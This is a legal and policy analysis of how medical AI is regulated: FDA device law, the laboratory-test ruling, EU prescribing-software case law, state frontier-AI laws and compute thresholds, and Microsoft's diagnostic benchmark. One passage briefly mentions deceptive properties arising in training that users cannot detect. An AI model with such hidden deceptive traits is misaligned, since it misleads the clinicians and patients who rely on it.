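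The judges did not discuss software, but the same conflict could arise under the 21st Century Cures Act. Suppose a language model suggests treatments to doctors from laboratory results and meets all four criteria for excluded decision support. A second version also analyzes a stream of sensor readings, so it is a device. The reasoning in *Genus* suggests that the FDA could not treat them alike by simply calling the first version a device, because Congress has excluded it. Bringing it back would take the formal finding of likely serious harm that the statute requires. The FDA also could not declare that the second version is not a device, but it could announce that it will not enforce device requirements against it.

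So the FDA can remove a difference in how it regulates two AI products fairly easily by relaxing the rules for one, but it may need Congress to tighten the rules for the other. Relaxing the rules may still be the wrong choice, because a sensor stream may create new ways for the model to fail, and *Bracco* lets the agency keep a difference it can explain.

Congress could name a type of AI software in statute, as it did with contrast agents. That would be more secure than guidance, but Congress would have to define the category well enough to keep up with the technology, and "generative AI" is probably a less stable concept than "contrast agent."

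### Laboratory tests as services

The next dispute concerned two ways of supplying the same kind of diagnostic test. A company that sells a test kit to laboratories has to follow the FDA's device rules. A laboratory can also design its own test, called a *laboratory-developed test*, and run it on samples that doctors send in. The FDA had long said that these tests were devices too, but it chose not to enforce the requirements for most of them.

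In May 2024 the FDA issued a rule to phase out that leniency over four years. The agency argued that laboratories had once developed such tests by hand for a single hospital, while large companies now ran complex genetic tests for patients across the country. An inaccurate result could lead to a missed diagnosis or the wrong treatment. The FDA estimated that the rule would initially affect about 79,000 tests at 1,181 laboratories and cost a total of between $12.57 billion and $78.99 billion over two decades.

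On 31 March 2025 Judge Sean Jordan, of the federal district court for the Eastern District of Texas, struck the rule down in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The statute defines a device with words such as "instrument", "machine" and "implant", which he read as referring to physical objects. He considered a laboratory-developed test a professional service. He compared the laboratory's work to a radiologist's reading of an X-ray, which is not a device even though the X-ray machine is. Papagiannopoulos, in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, gives this comparison and a similar one about a heart surgeon, whose operation does not become a device just because it involves instruments.

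Jordan also relied on the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, which put laboratories under a different federal agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services. He argued that Congress would have had little reason to pass the law if the FDA had already had power over laboratories' tests. He also found it implausible that thousands of laboratory professionals had been breaking the law for decades, protected only by a policy that the FDA could withdraw at any time.

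His argument from the 1988 law is open to question. That law covers how reliably a laboratory measures something in a sample, but it provides no meaningful review of whether the measurement identifies or predicts a disease (*clinical validity*). Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025) criticizes Jordan for not engaging with this distinction, which both agencies had considered a key reason for the rule. The distinction also matters for AI, because software can calculate a sepsis score exactly as its developer intended and still be poor at predicting sepsis.

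The government did not appeal, and the FDA rescinded the rule in September 2025. Congress has considered several bills on the subject since 2007 but has passed none. Most laboratory-developed tests therefore get no federal check of their clinical validity, although New York reviews some tests before laboratories may offer them there.

### Could a hospital's own model be a service?

A hospital's data scientists might train a sepsis model on its patients' data and use it only on its own wards. The hospital, like a laboratory that runs its own test, would not be selling a product.

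Lawyers began to consider this kind of argument soon after the ruling. Papagiannopoulos thinks Jordan's reasoning could come up in disputes over clinical decision support and AI in hospitals. In National Law Review's *District Court Strikes Down FDA’s LDT Rule* (2025), lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs ask whether the FDA may now have to reach a different conclusion about software-only products. Neither source predicts that a court would agree or deals specifically with models that hospitals build for themselves.

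The broadest version of the argument, that software cannot be a device because it isn't a physical object, is probably wrong. The Cures Act's software exclusions would be largely pointless if software had never counted as a device. Jordan used the same kind of reasoning against the FDA when he discussed the 1988 law.

A hospital would do better to argue only that its in-house use of a model is part of the care it provides. Jordan held that laboratories do not "manufacture" devices when they assemble the components of a test, and a hospital could say the same about assembling its own software. But his reasoning depended partly on the separate federal system for laboratories, which includes inspections and several rounds of proficiency testing a year, and hospital algorithms have no equivalent. Jordan also described tests that trained professionals perform, while a sepsis model that scores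 every patient automatically looks more like the X-ray machine in his comparison than the radiologist.

A hospital that starts from a commercial foundation model has a weaker case. Jordan defined laboratory-developed tests as ones that professionals develop and perform "within a single clinical laboratory", but, as Papagiannopoulos points out, he did not explain what would happen if more than one organization developed the test. If a hospital adapts a model that an AI company trained, two organizations have developed it. Sharing the adapted model with other hospitals would add another problem. Ropes & Gray think the ruling's logic still allows the FDA to regulate laboratories that distribute components of a test, including software algorithms.

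On this reading, a hospital that builds and uses its own model has a plausible but untested argument, and one that adapts a vendor's model has a weaker one. Other judges do not have to follow Jordan, even though his order canceled the rule nationwide. If they did, a company might need FDA clearance for a sepsis alarm that a hospital could build and use without it, even though a missed case would be just as dangerous. The hospital may know its own patients better, but that helps little unless somebody checks how well the model works on them.

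### Prescribing software in Europe

Snitem, a trade association for medical technology companies, and Philips France challenged a 2014 French decree that required national certification for software that helps doctors prescribe drugs. Snitem argued that some of its members' software was a medical device. Some of this software already carried the CE mark, which shows that a device meets EU requirements. Member states may not put extra obstacles in the way of devices with the mark, so if prescribing software was a device, France could not require a second certificate.

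The French court referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which held in *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017) that software is a device if it uses a patient's own data to detect contraindications, drug interactions or excessive doses. The software doesn't need to act on the body, because classification under EU law depends on what the manufacturer intends it to do, not on how it produces its effect.

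That purpose must be specifically medical, and use in a hospital is not enough. The court gave examples of software that is not a device:

- software that only stores, collects or transmits patient data;
- software that only tells the doctor the generic name of a drug;
- software that only displays the contraindications listed in the manufacturer's instructions.

The court also endorsed a distinction in the European Commission's guidelines between software that creates or changes medical information about a particular patient and software that only searches a digital library. If a product has several modules, only those that meet the device definition need the CE mark. The outcome can differ under American law, where software that warns a doctor about drug interactions could fall outside the device definition if it met all four criteria for decision support.

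The judgment interpreted a 1993 directive that the EU has since replaced with its Medical Device Regulation. *When Does Stand-Alone Software Qualify as a Medical Device*, by Minssen, Mimler and Mak, considers what the judgment implies for the next generation of medical devices. The judgment's distinction between searching and analyzing is hard to apply to a language model, because the same model can do both in one conversation. A doctor might ask for the contraindications listed in a blood thinner's instructions, which resembles a library search. If the doctor then pastes in a patient's medication list and asks whether the drug is safe, the model is doing what the court described as the function of a medical device.

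Under the guidelines, the manufacturer should identify the boundaries between modules, but a language model has no obvious boundaries. A developer could build separate tools around the model, for example by blocking patient data in the reference tool, but the block would have to work reliably to be a real restriction. The seller's stated purpose also matters. The court repeated that general-purpose software does not become a medical device just because someone uses it in health care, so under this judgment a doctor's use of an ordinary chatbot would not make it one.

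### Guidance after *Loper Bright*

The Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* on 28 June 2024. Judges must now decide for themselves whether an agency has acted within its authority, as BioSpace's *Fate of FDA’s Laboratory-Developed Test Final Rule Hints at Chevron Overturn’s Ramifications* explains.

Lawyers disagree about how much the end of *Chevron* deference mattered for laboratory-developed tests. Papagiannopoulos suggests that the FDA might have won under *Chevron* because it had claimed authority over these tests for decades. The Squire Patton Boggs lawyers doubt that the change affected the result, because Jordan found the statute clear and courts never deferred to unreasonable readings of clear statutes. They are right about the opinion as written, but whether a statute is clear is a matter of judgment. Ropes & Gray note that Jordan found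 no ambiguity despite the government's substantial arguments.

The earlier cases also suggest some caution about how much *Loper Bright* has changed, since Genus won its case under *Chevron*, and so did Prevor on its reading of the statute. *Loper Bright* matters most where the text can support more than one reading. The FDA has still lost an advantage that extended well beyond formal rules, because the D.C. Circuit had given *Chevron* deference even to interpretations in the agency's letters to companies.

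No court has yet applied *Loper Bright* to the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support, but parts of the guidance look vulnerable. A judge would no longer have to accept the FDA's reading of the statute just because it was reasonable. The FDA's view that software with a single answer doesn't provide "recommendations" relies heavily on that word being plural. Its treatment of a stored file of genetic variants as a "pattern" is also open to challenge, although the agency can reply that the data originally came from a sequencing machine. Independent judgment will not always favor developers, however. The statute itself excludes software that analyzes medical images from the exemption, so a company with an AI tool for reading scans has little to gain from it.

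A developer also needs a reason to sue. The FDA now uses enforcement discretion for much of the software that gives a single appropriate recommendation, so companies selling it have little to challenge until the policy changes. WHOOP might have asked a court whether estimating blood pressure is inherently diagnostic, but the FDA relaxed its policy and closed the case.

Developers of urgent tools have a stronger incentive to sue, because the FDA still enforces device requirements against them. A company with a sepsis alarm could raise the critics' objection about urgency in court. The FDA would probably answer that doctors in an emergency have no time to review the basis for an alert, which is largely a factual claim about how hospitals work. *Loper Bright* did not end deference to agencies on factual questions, so the company would need evidence that doctors can check its alerts in the time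 they have.

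## Can obligations attach to what a model is able to do?

A capability trigger would avoid most disputes over product categories, such as whether software is a device, a service or part of a drug, because its duties would apply to the AI model before anyone built it into a product. But the law would need a way to tell which models are capable enough to cover. Legislators have mostly relied on the amount of computing used in training and the size of the developer. They could also test what a model can do.

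### Training compute as a stand-in

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators like it because, for a given type of model, it correlates strongly with capability and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high threshold also exempts small companies.

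For a dense model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, engineers commonly estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a word or part of a word. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters during training takes about four more. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, just above the threshold of 10²⁶ in California's SB 53. A model with half as many parameters, trained on the same text, would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, and the law would not cover it.

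A specialized medical model could be far smaller. One with 7 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens, would need about 8.4 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/1,200 of the threshold. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the total, but training the trillion-parameter model on another billion tokens of clinical notes would add only 0.005% to its compute.

Compute also gives regulators some warning. According to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), regulators can track the computing hardware and energy that large training runs require to see which companies are scaling up, and can roughly predict how capable the resulting models will be. This works only while scale remains the main source of new capabilities.

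### Capability tests and company size

A law could instead depend on test results, for instance by covering any model that gives a novice substantial help with planning a biological attack. This seems to match the risk more closely, but the Carnegie Endowment paper *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes several difficulties. Researchers disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Such properties may also appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding a dangerous capability brings a company under regulation, the company has a reason not to look for it.

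SB 53 reduces that last problem by using compute as the trigger, so a company can't escape the law by declining to test. It makes assessment one of the duties by requiring large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

Revenue and research spending don't directly measure what a model can do. But the companies with the most capable models tend to be large, and large companies can better afford to comply.

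### What California, New York and Illinois require

A separate legal category for the most advanced models is one of the few concrete proposals that industry and government have mostly agreed on, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. Three US states now have such laws, all of which use both compute and revenue. The EU's AI Act sets a lower compute threshold.

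| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Who is covered | Developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same | Same |
| Who owes the heaviest duties | Covered developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| What those developers owe | Publish and follow a safety framework; send the state assessments of catastrophic risk | Publish and follow a safety framework; file disclosures with the state | Publish a safety framework; send the state summaries of risk assessments; undergo an annual independent audit |
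| Deadline for reporting critical incidents | Normally 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the law's four main duties as the framework, a public report before the release of a new frontier model, the risk assessments and the incident reports.

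Amendments to New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The amended law also gives the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains, so the details could still change without another vote in the legislature.

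Illinois has gone furthest by requiring an annual audit by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes this as a compliance audit and says the other two states have no equivalent. Lawyers agree that the audits begin in 2028 but disagree about which other duties begin then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the framework duties also begin that year, while American Legal Blogger says transparency reporting does.

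Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine consider the three laws similar enough to form a de facto national standard, because developers of frontier models will operate in all three states. A capability trigger is therefore workable, at least for a small number of very large companies.

### Why a clinical error falls outside these laws

Most state AI laws and proposals focus on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, but New York's targets catastrophic harm, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. California's and Illinois's laws also target catastrophic harm, and a single missed case of sepsis is far too small to qualify as that.

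Scale isn't the only obstacle. If a developer updated its model and sepsis alarms in hundreds of hospitals started missing cases that same night, more than 50 patients might die. The failure would probably still not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53, because it would involve no weapon, cyberattack, serious crime or loss of control, and the developer might not have to report it.

The public report on each new model is a little more useful to a hospital. It has to list the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, but it doesn't have to include how often the model gets a diagnosis or a dose wrong. Illinois's audits won't provide those error rates if they only check that a company has followed the law and its own framework.

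Legislators could still attach clinical duties to the same trigger.

### The case for a capability trigger

The strongest reason to attach obligations to capability is that this puts duties on the company that controls training. The model developer chooses the training data, decides when to update the model and can test it before anyone else has access. A device sponsor that rents the model usually can't do any of this. Ball and Ramakrishnan make a similar point about deception, arguing that a model's users have little ability to detect dangerous properties that arose in training. Users also have little ability to detect more ordinary faults from training, such as outdated information about a drug interaction.

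A duty on the model developer would also cover every product built on the model. The reference tool, the bedside monitor and the consumer app all run on one model. If that model tends to confuse two units of measurement, the three companies might each have to discover the fault separately, and the app's maker might have no legal duty to look for it. If the model developer had to test for such faults and publish what it found, all three companies would benefit. They would still need to test their own products, because performance also depends on the setting, as it did with Epic's sepsis model.

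A capability trigger doesn't depend on marketing either. Under a rule based on what the technology could measure, WHOOP's redesign of its blood pressure display would not have affected its obligations. A capability trigger would also cover general chatbots that people consult about their symptoms, even if the seller has never offered them for that purpose.

### How capable models escape a compute threshold

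Compute has become a weaker proxy for capability since legislators first adopted it. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in September 2024, which had the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Around that time OpenAI released o1, which was trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. It did much better than other frontier models at mathematics and coding. The far smaller o1-mini also outperformed many frontier models in those areas, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold.

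How well such models perform depends on their training and on how much computing they use while answering, known as *inference compute*. A hospital tool might let a model work on a case for several minutes, while a free app might cut the same model off after a few seconds. The app's users could get noticeably worse answers, even though the model's training compute would be identical in both products.

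Even counting the operations is harder than the formula suggests. Developers use existing models to generate training data for new ones, and they restart training runs that fail. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the computing used to generate that data should count, and whether work repeated after a failed run should count twice. If states answer these questions differently, the same model could be covered in one state but not in another. Developers could also exploit the ambiguity to stay just under the threshold.

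Legislators can raise or lower the compute threshold, and California has to review its definition every year. Such changes help when cheaper computing gradually brings less advanced models over a fixed threshold, but they don't make compute a better measure of what a model can do.

Small models can also gain abilities from large ones through *distillation*, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs. New York's original text covered some distilled models if their training cost more than $5 million in compute, while California's law doesn't explicitly address them, according to JD Supra. A startup could distill a frontier model's answers to clinical questions into a model small enough to run on a hospital's own computers. That model could be good at medicine even if its training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

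### When better models are safer

A more basic objection is that capability doesn't determine harm, and in medicine less capable models often do more harm. The state laws target dangers that grow as models improve, such as help with making weapons, whereas clinical errors tend to become rarer. Epic's first sepsis model, for example, was a problem because it predicted sepsis poorly. A trigger that applied only to models with a high level of medical skill would miss the models most likely to make such errors.

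A model known to make few errors could do more total harm than a bad one that nobody trusts, because more people will use it, and doctors and patients may rely on it more heavily and check its answers less often. But the harm depends on who uses the model and how carefully, which a test of the model alone can't measure.

### Regulating the developer as a company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating the whole company instead, once it passes a financial threshold. Their sample text sets that threshold at more than $1 billion a year spent on developing broadly capable AI. They argue that the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models, and that lawmakers can follow a budget more easily than a training method.

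They also point to risks that no single model creates, which rules about individual models could miss. A company might fail to protect a valuable algorithm from foreign spies, or it might combine hundreds of small models into a system more dangerous than one large model.

Their main comparison is with banking. Many rules for banks depend on the institution's size, because a failure in its processes can make a safe financial product risky overnight. Drug law works product by product, and a medicine usually can't become riskier because of something the manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. Medical AI doesn't fit either approach neatly. The FDA clears an AI device as a product, but if the device relies on a model that runs on the developer's servers, an update to the model can change the device's answers after clearance. That is a good argument for regulating how developers manage updates.

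The proposal also has weaknesses. Spending, like compute, is a proxy, and the trends that Ball and Ramakrishnan cite against compute thresholds also weaken the case for a spending threshold. If better methods let a company build a powerful model with less computing, they may also let it do so for much less than $1 billion. Somebody would also have to make judgments about capability to decide which projects qualify, because the sample text covers research that aims at abilities "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition".

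The choice of financial measure also matters. A startup that spends $2 billion on research before it has any customers would meet Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, but it would not owe the heaviest duties in the three states, because those duties depend on revenue.

For patients, the biggest gap in Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach is in who it would cover. They explicitly leave aside narrow systems that perform specific tasks, and they don't claim their approach should be the only one. A small company with a faulty sepsis alarm would fall outside it, so medicine would still need product rules.

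Ball and Ramakrishnan allow for a mixed approach, in which a property of the model triggers duties that cover the company's wider activities. The state laws are close to this, since training a large model brings a developer under the law and the framework then covers how the company manages risk. According to Lawfare, the executive branch is considering another company-based option, a self-regulatory organization for AI. All frontier developers would have to follow its rules, though they could appeal to a government supervisor and then to the courts. Critics worry that the industry would capture such a body or that the body's rules would stifle development.

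### Microsoft's test of diagnostic skill

A medical capability trigger would need a measure of medical skill. One candidate is the test that Microsoft used in a study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The study evaluated the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a system that directs a general language model to act as a panel of doctors. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes five roles, which include keeping a ranked list of likely diagnoses, choosing tests, challenging the leading theory and keeping costs down.

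The researchers turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 emergency department records into interactive exercises. A doctor or AI starts with a short summary of the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. One AI model has the full record and reveals only the information requested. Another compares the final diagnosis with the documented one.

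ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On the emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%. Without reference materials, the physicians correctly diagnosed 22% of the journal cases, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

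This is a large difference, and the test is more realistic than a multiple-choice exam because the AI has to work out what information it needs. The comparison is still somewhat unfair to doctors because each physician worked alone, while in practice specialists or teams would usually handle cases as hard as the journal's.

If somebody in the simulation ordered a test that the real patient had never had, the AI holding the record made up a plausible result. This seems to have worked reasonably well. When doctors reviewed 508 of its responses for the earlier version of the study, they flagged only eight as possibly inappropriate.

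The choice of cases matters more for a legal threshold. Every patient in the journal cases had a condition that editors found worth publishing. A high score on such cases is weak evidence of whether the system would order unnecessary tests for someone with a minor illness, or recognize that someone is well. The study also did not measure treatment or patients' health afterwards. Microsoft plans a study of patients interacting with the system at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, but it has not given a start date.

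### Which models a medical threshold would cover

Nori and colleagues' results suggest that a law covering any model that beats generalist doctors on this test would cover most general-purpose models from the leading companies. Physicians without reference materials scored 20% on the journal cases in that version of the study. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 49.3% and its o3 model 78.6%, with only a short prompt and none of Microsoft's orchestration. OpenAI built both as general-purpose models, and newer ones are more capable.

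Another *Science* study found a similar result with a different general model, OpenAI's o1. It consistently outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). A medical threshold set at the level of an ordinary doctor would therefore cover models that companies sell mainly for writing software and models they never offer for patient care.

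If the threshold were raised to 80%, o3 on its own would fall just below it, but with MAI-DxO in its most accurate setting it reached 85.5%. The extra skill came from software that Microsoft wrote around OpenAI's model, so it isn't obvious which company should owe the duty. Microsoft's method raised the scores of models from several companies by 11 percentage points on average. A developer could therefore release a model below the threshold, and another company could raise it above the threshold a week later.

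The result would also depend heavily on which skill the law tested. The models that Mass General Brigham tested were much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at listing the possible diagnoses. A model could outperform doctors on rare diseases and still underestimate the severity of an asthma attack, as ChatGPT Health did.

Developers might respond to a threshold by avoiding medical tests or by training their models to refuse medical questions. At present they have the opposite incentive, because a high score is good publicity and carries no legal duties. Microsoft, for example, announced its results under the title *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

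A threshold that covers nearly every frontier model could work only if the duties were fairly light. Requiring a clinical trial for a coding model would cost a lot and help hardly any patients. It would be more reasonable to require every frontier developer to publish results on standard medical tests, warn device sponsors before changing a model, and accept reports of clinical errors. A separate medical threshold adds little for duties like these, because the states' existing tests of compute and revenue already identify most of the same companies without requiring agreement on what counts as medical skill. A compute threshold would miss the startup with a small distilled model, and a medical test would catch it only if somebody had to run the test before the model went on sale.

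## Can obligations attach to how the AI is actually used?

A capability rule treats a model the same way whether it is drafting a hospital's parking instructions or advising someone with chest pain. A use rule can treat these cases differently, but "use" can mean two things in law. It can mean the use that a seller claims or intends, which the FDA can assess before a product goes on sale, or what people actually do with the product afterwards. For example, a health app may be intended to teach people about diabetes, but people may also use it to decide how much insulin to take.

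### How the FDA proves what a seller intends

The FDA can look beyond a seller's claims to determine a product's intended use. When the agency revised its regulation on intended use in 2021, some companies and trade groups argued that only promotional claims should count as evidence. The FDA disagreed, quoting four dissenting Supreme Court justices who had pointed out that the statute uses the word "intended", not "claimed". It also cited decades of cases in which courts had considered any relevant evidence.

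Some of those cases depended partly on what customers did. *United States v. Travia* (2001) concerned people accused of selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert. The balloons had no labels or advertisements, but the court said they didn't need any, because buyers could tell from the setting what the gas was for. In a 1992 case about surgeons' gloves, another court said that a product's intended use depends on the actual circumstances of its sale, including who buys it and how they use it.

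In these cases, actual use was evidence of what the seller intended. Intent is harder to infer when a seller knows about a use but does nothing to encourage it. The regulation used to contain a sentence that seemed to make a manufacturer responsible for an off-label use (one outside the product's authorized purpose) just because it knew about it. *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends* (Shapiro, 2021) recounts how the FDA proposed deleting the sentence in 2015 and did so six years later. Under the current text, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR § 801.4* (2022), a firm is not treated as intending a new use for an authorized or exempt device "based solely on" its knowledge that health care providers use the device that way.

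This limit is justified because doctors may lawfully use devices off-label, and manufacturers hear about it through complaints, sales visits and medical journals. If knowledge alone were enough, a doctor's lawful choice could put the manufacturer in breach of the law. Manufacturers would also have a reason to avoid finding out how doctors use their products, which would be bad for safety.

But the protection doesn't cover products that have never been through the FDA's system, or cases where patients use a product on their own. In those cases, the seller's knowledge of an unadvertised use can still count as evidence of intent, and the regulation doesn't specify how much more evidence the FDA would need.

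### General chatbots as health advisers

OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. Its ChatGPT Health product lets users connect their medical records and wellness apps, and Anthropic announced similar connections for its Claude chatbot the same month. OpenAI said ChatGPT Health was meant to support medical care, not replace it, and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

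OpenAI therefore knows that people use its general chatbot for health. The limit in the regulation does not protect the company, because the FDA has not authorized ChatGPT and most of these users are not health care providers. Still, the company's knowledge is fairly weak evidence that it intends a medical use. A chatbot has thousands of purposes, unlike a balloon of laughing gas at a rock concert, which has one obvious purpose, and OpenAI would probably sell much the same product if nobody asked ChatGPT about health.

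The FDA also said in 2021 that a seller's claims may matter more for products with no therapeutic benefit or physiological effect, and gave honey as an example. A chatbot has no direct effect on the body either, which might help its maker. But the comparison is limited, because honey does not cure the diseases its sellers have claimed it cures, while a chatbot can give advice that changes a patient's treatment.

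The evidence is stronger for ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI offers specifically for health questions. The disclaimer helps the company only a little, because courts have refused to let labels such as "not for drug use" hide a seller's real purpose, and the FDA took the same view of WHOOP's disclaimers. OpenAI could correctly reply that explaining a laboratory result is different from diagnosing a disease, but a user can move from one to the other with a single follow-up question.

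The FDA's January 2026 guidance on decision support left health chatbots without a specific policy. Ong and colleagues had complained a year earlier that developers kept releasing public apps built on language models without approval, even when the apps met the American and European definitions of a medical device.

Some states have acted on part of the problem. Since January 2026, California's AB 489 has prohibited AI companies from using terms that imply their products provide licensed medical care. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act will apply from 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, the act prohibits companies from representing a chatbot's answers as equivalent to licensed professional services and requires them to have procedures for users at risk of suicide. It also requires them to estimate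 users' ages and to protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and simulated emotional dependence. But neither law sets a standard for how accurate a chatbot must be about a rash or a drug dose.

### Why the FDA leaves medical practice to others

The FDA has much less power over doctors than over manufacturers. Under 21 U.S.C. 396, federal device law does not limit a health care practitioner's authority to prescribe or administer a legally marketed device for any condition, within a legitimate relationship with a patient. The FDA can still restrict how companies sell, label and promote the device.

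This protection once limited even the FDA's power to ban devices. In 2020 the agency banned electric shock devices used to stop people from hurting themselves or others, but not similar devices used for other purposes, such as helping people to quit smoking. The D.C. Circuit struck down the ban in 2021, in *Judge Rotenberg Educational Center v. FDA*, because banning a device for one use but not for others interfered with the practice of medicine. Congress responded in 2022 by allowing the FDA to ban a device for particular uses. The agency could now ban particular uses of an AI device, but it has only ever banned a handful of devices, so bans are not a practical way to supervise everyday use.

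States regulate medical practice. A licensing board can discipline a doctor for careless use of software, and an injured patient can sue for malpractice. The court then asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. A doctor who sends a feverish patient home because a sepsis alarm did not go off has to meet that standard whether or not the FDA cleared the alarm. Malpractice law is therefore fully a use rule, and it already applies to every AI tool a doctor uses.

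However, malpractice law works only after somebody has been hurt. The patient or the family has to find out that software played a part, and then prove that better care would have changed the outcome. Proving this is difficult with sepsis, because some patients die even when doctors catch it early.

Relying on doctors' liability also assumes that doctors can catch the software's mistakes. Carra and colleagues note that proposals for managing the risks of medical language models focus on training users and then holding them liable. They consider this approach especially doubtful for a chatbot that teaches medicine, because its users may not know enough to question the answers. People who consult a chatbot at home have the same problem, and because they have no doctor to sue, they would have to bring a claim against the company.

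### Rules for hospitals and clinics

Legislators and regulators can also write duties for deployers in advance. The table compares a federal rule, a California law and the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026).

| Rule | Use that triggers the duty | What the deployer must do | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210 | A provider that receives federal health funds uses a tool to support clinical decisions | Make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age or similar traits as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination | May 2025 |
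| California AB 3030 | A hospital or clinic uses generative AI to write to a patient about clinical matters | Say that AI generated the message, and explain how to reach a person | January 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | An organization uses an automated output that materially influences a decision about access to health care, insurance, jobs or other listed services | Give notice beforehand; explain an adverse decision within 30 days; offer human review where commercially reasonable | January 2027 |

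The federal rule is the purest example of a use trigger. It covers any tool that supports clinical decisions, even a paper flowchart, regardless of whether software counts as a medical device or how much computing went into training it. A hospital that uses a kidney function formula with a race adjustment, for example, has to consider whether the adjustment could lead to worse care for some patients. But the rule deals only with discrimination, so a sepsis model that performs equally badly for everyone would not violate it. The rule also does not bind developers unless they too receive federal health funds.

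Under California's AB 3030, a hospital does not have to include the notice if a licensed provider reads and reviews the AI's draft before it reaches the patient. This gives hospitals a reason to have someone check the drafts, which is probably more useful to patients than a disclaimer. The check works less well when the reviewer is a tired doctor with many drafts to approve, since automation bias affects people reviewing messages just as it does those reviewing diagnoses.

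A separate set of California privacy rules, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a standard for human review. The rules cover health care decisions that a business makes without human involvement. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), reviewers count as involved only if they know how to interpret the system's output, analyze it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is a better test than whether somebody opened the message, but it is much harder to verify from outside. It also matters less for hospitals, because many are nonprofits, which California's privacy law generally doesn't cover.

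### Colorado's law and its exemptions

Colorado's 2024 AI law would have required developers and deployers to take care to avoid algorithmic discrimination, and deployers to run risk management programs and assess the impact of their systems. The legislature replaced that law in May 2026, before it took effect, as Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) explains. The new law is less ambitious and relies mainly on notices, explanations and documentation. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and usually has to give violators 60 days to fix the problem first.

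The detailed rules were still in draft in late October. The attorney general's office had said it would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this statement does not bind the office and gives businesses nothing concrete to plan around. Device makers that rely on the FDA's enforcement discretion face similar uncertainty.

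The law lists health care among its covered services, but two exemptions remove most of medicine from it. The first is for organizations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, which include most hospitals and health insurers, and for contractors that handle patient data for them. These organizations are exempt from the main duties except when they make decisions about jobs, but they must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and a fuller explanation if AI helps decide who gets financial assistance. The second exemption is for medical devices "subject to oversight" by the FDA. So although the law's obligations are triggered by use, whether they apply to many products still depends on the regulatory pathway.

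The law covers few uses of the three products from the start of this discussion. The bedside monitor is exempt as a device. The doctors' reference tool is exempt when a hospital covered by HIPAA uses it. The consumer app probably falls outside the law because its customers make their own decisions, and the law covers decisions that somebody else makes about them.

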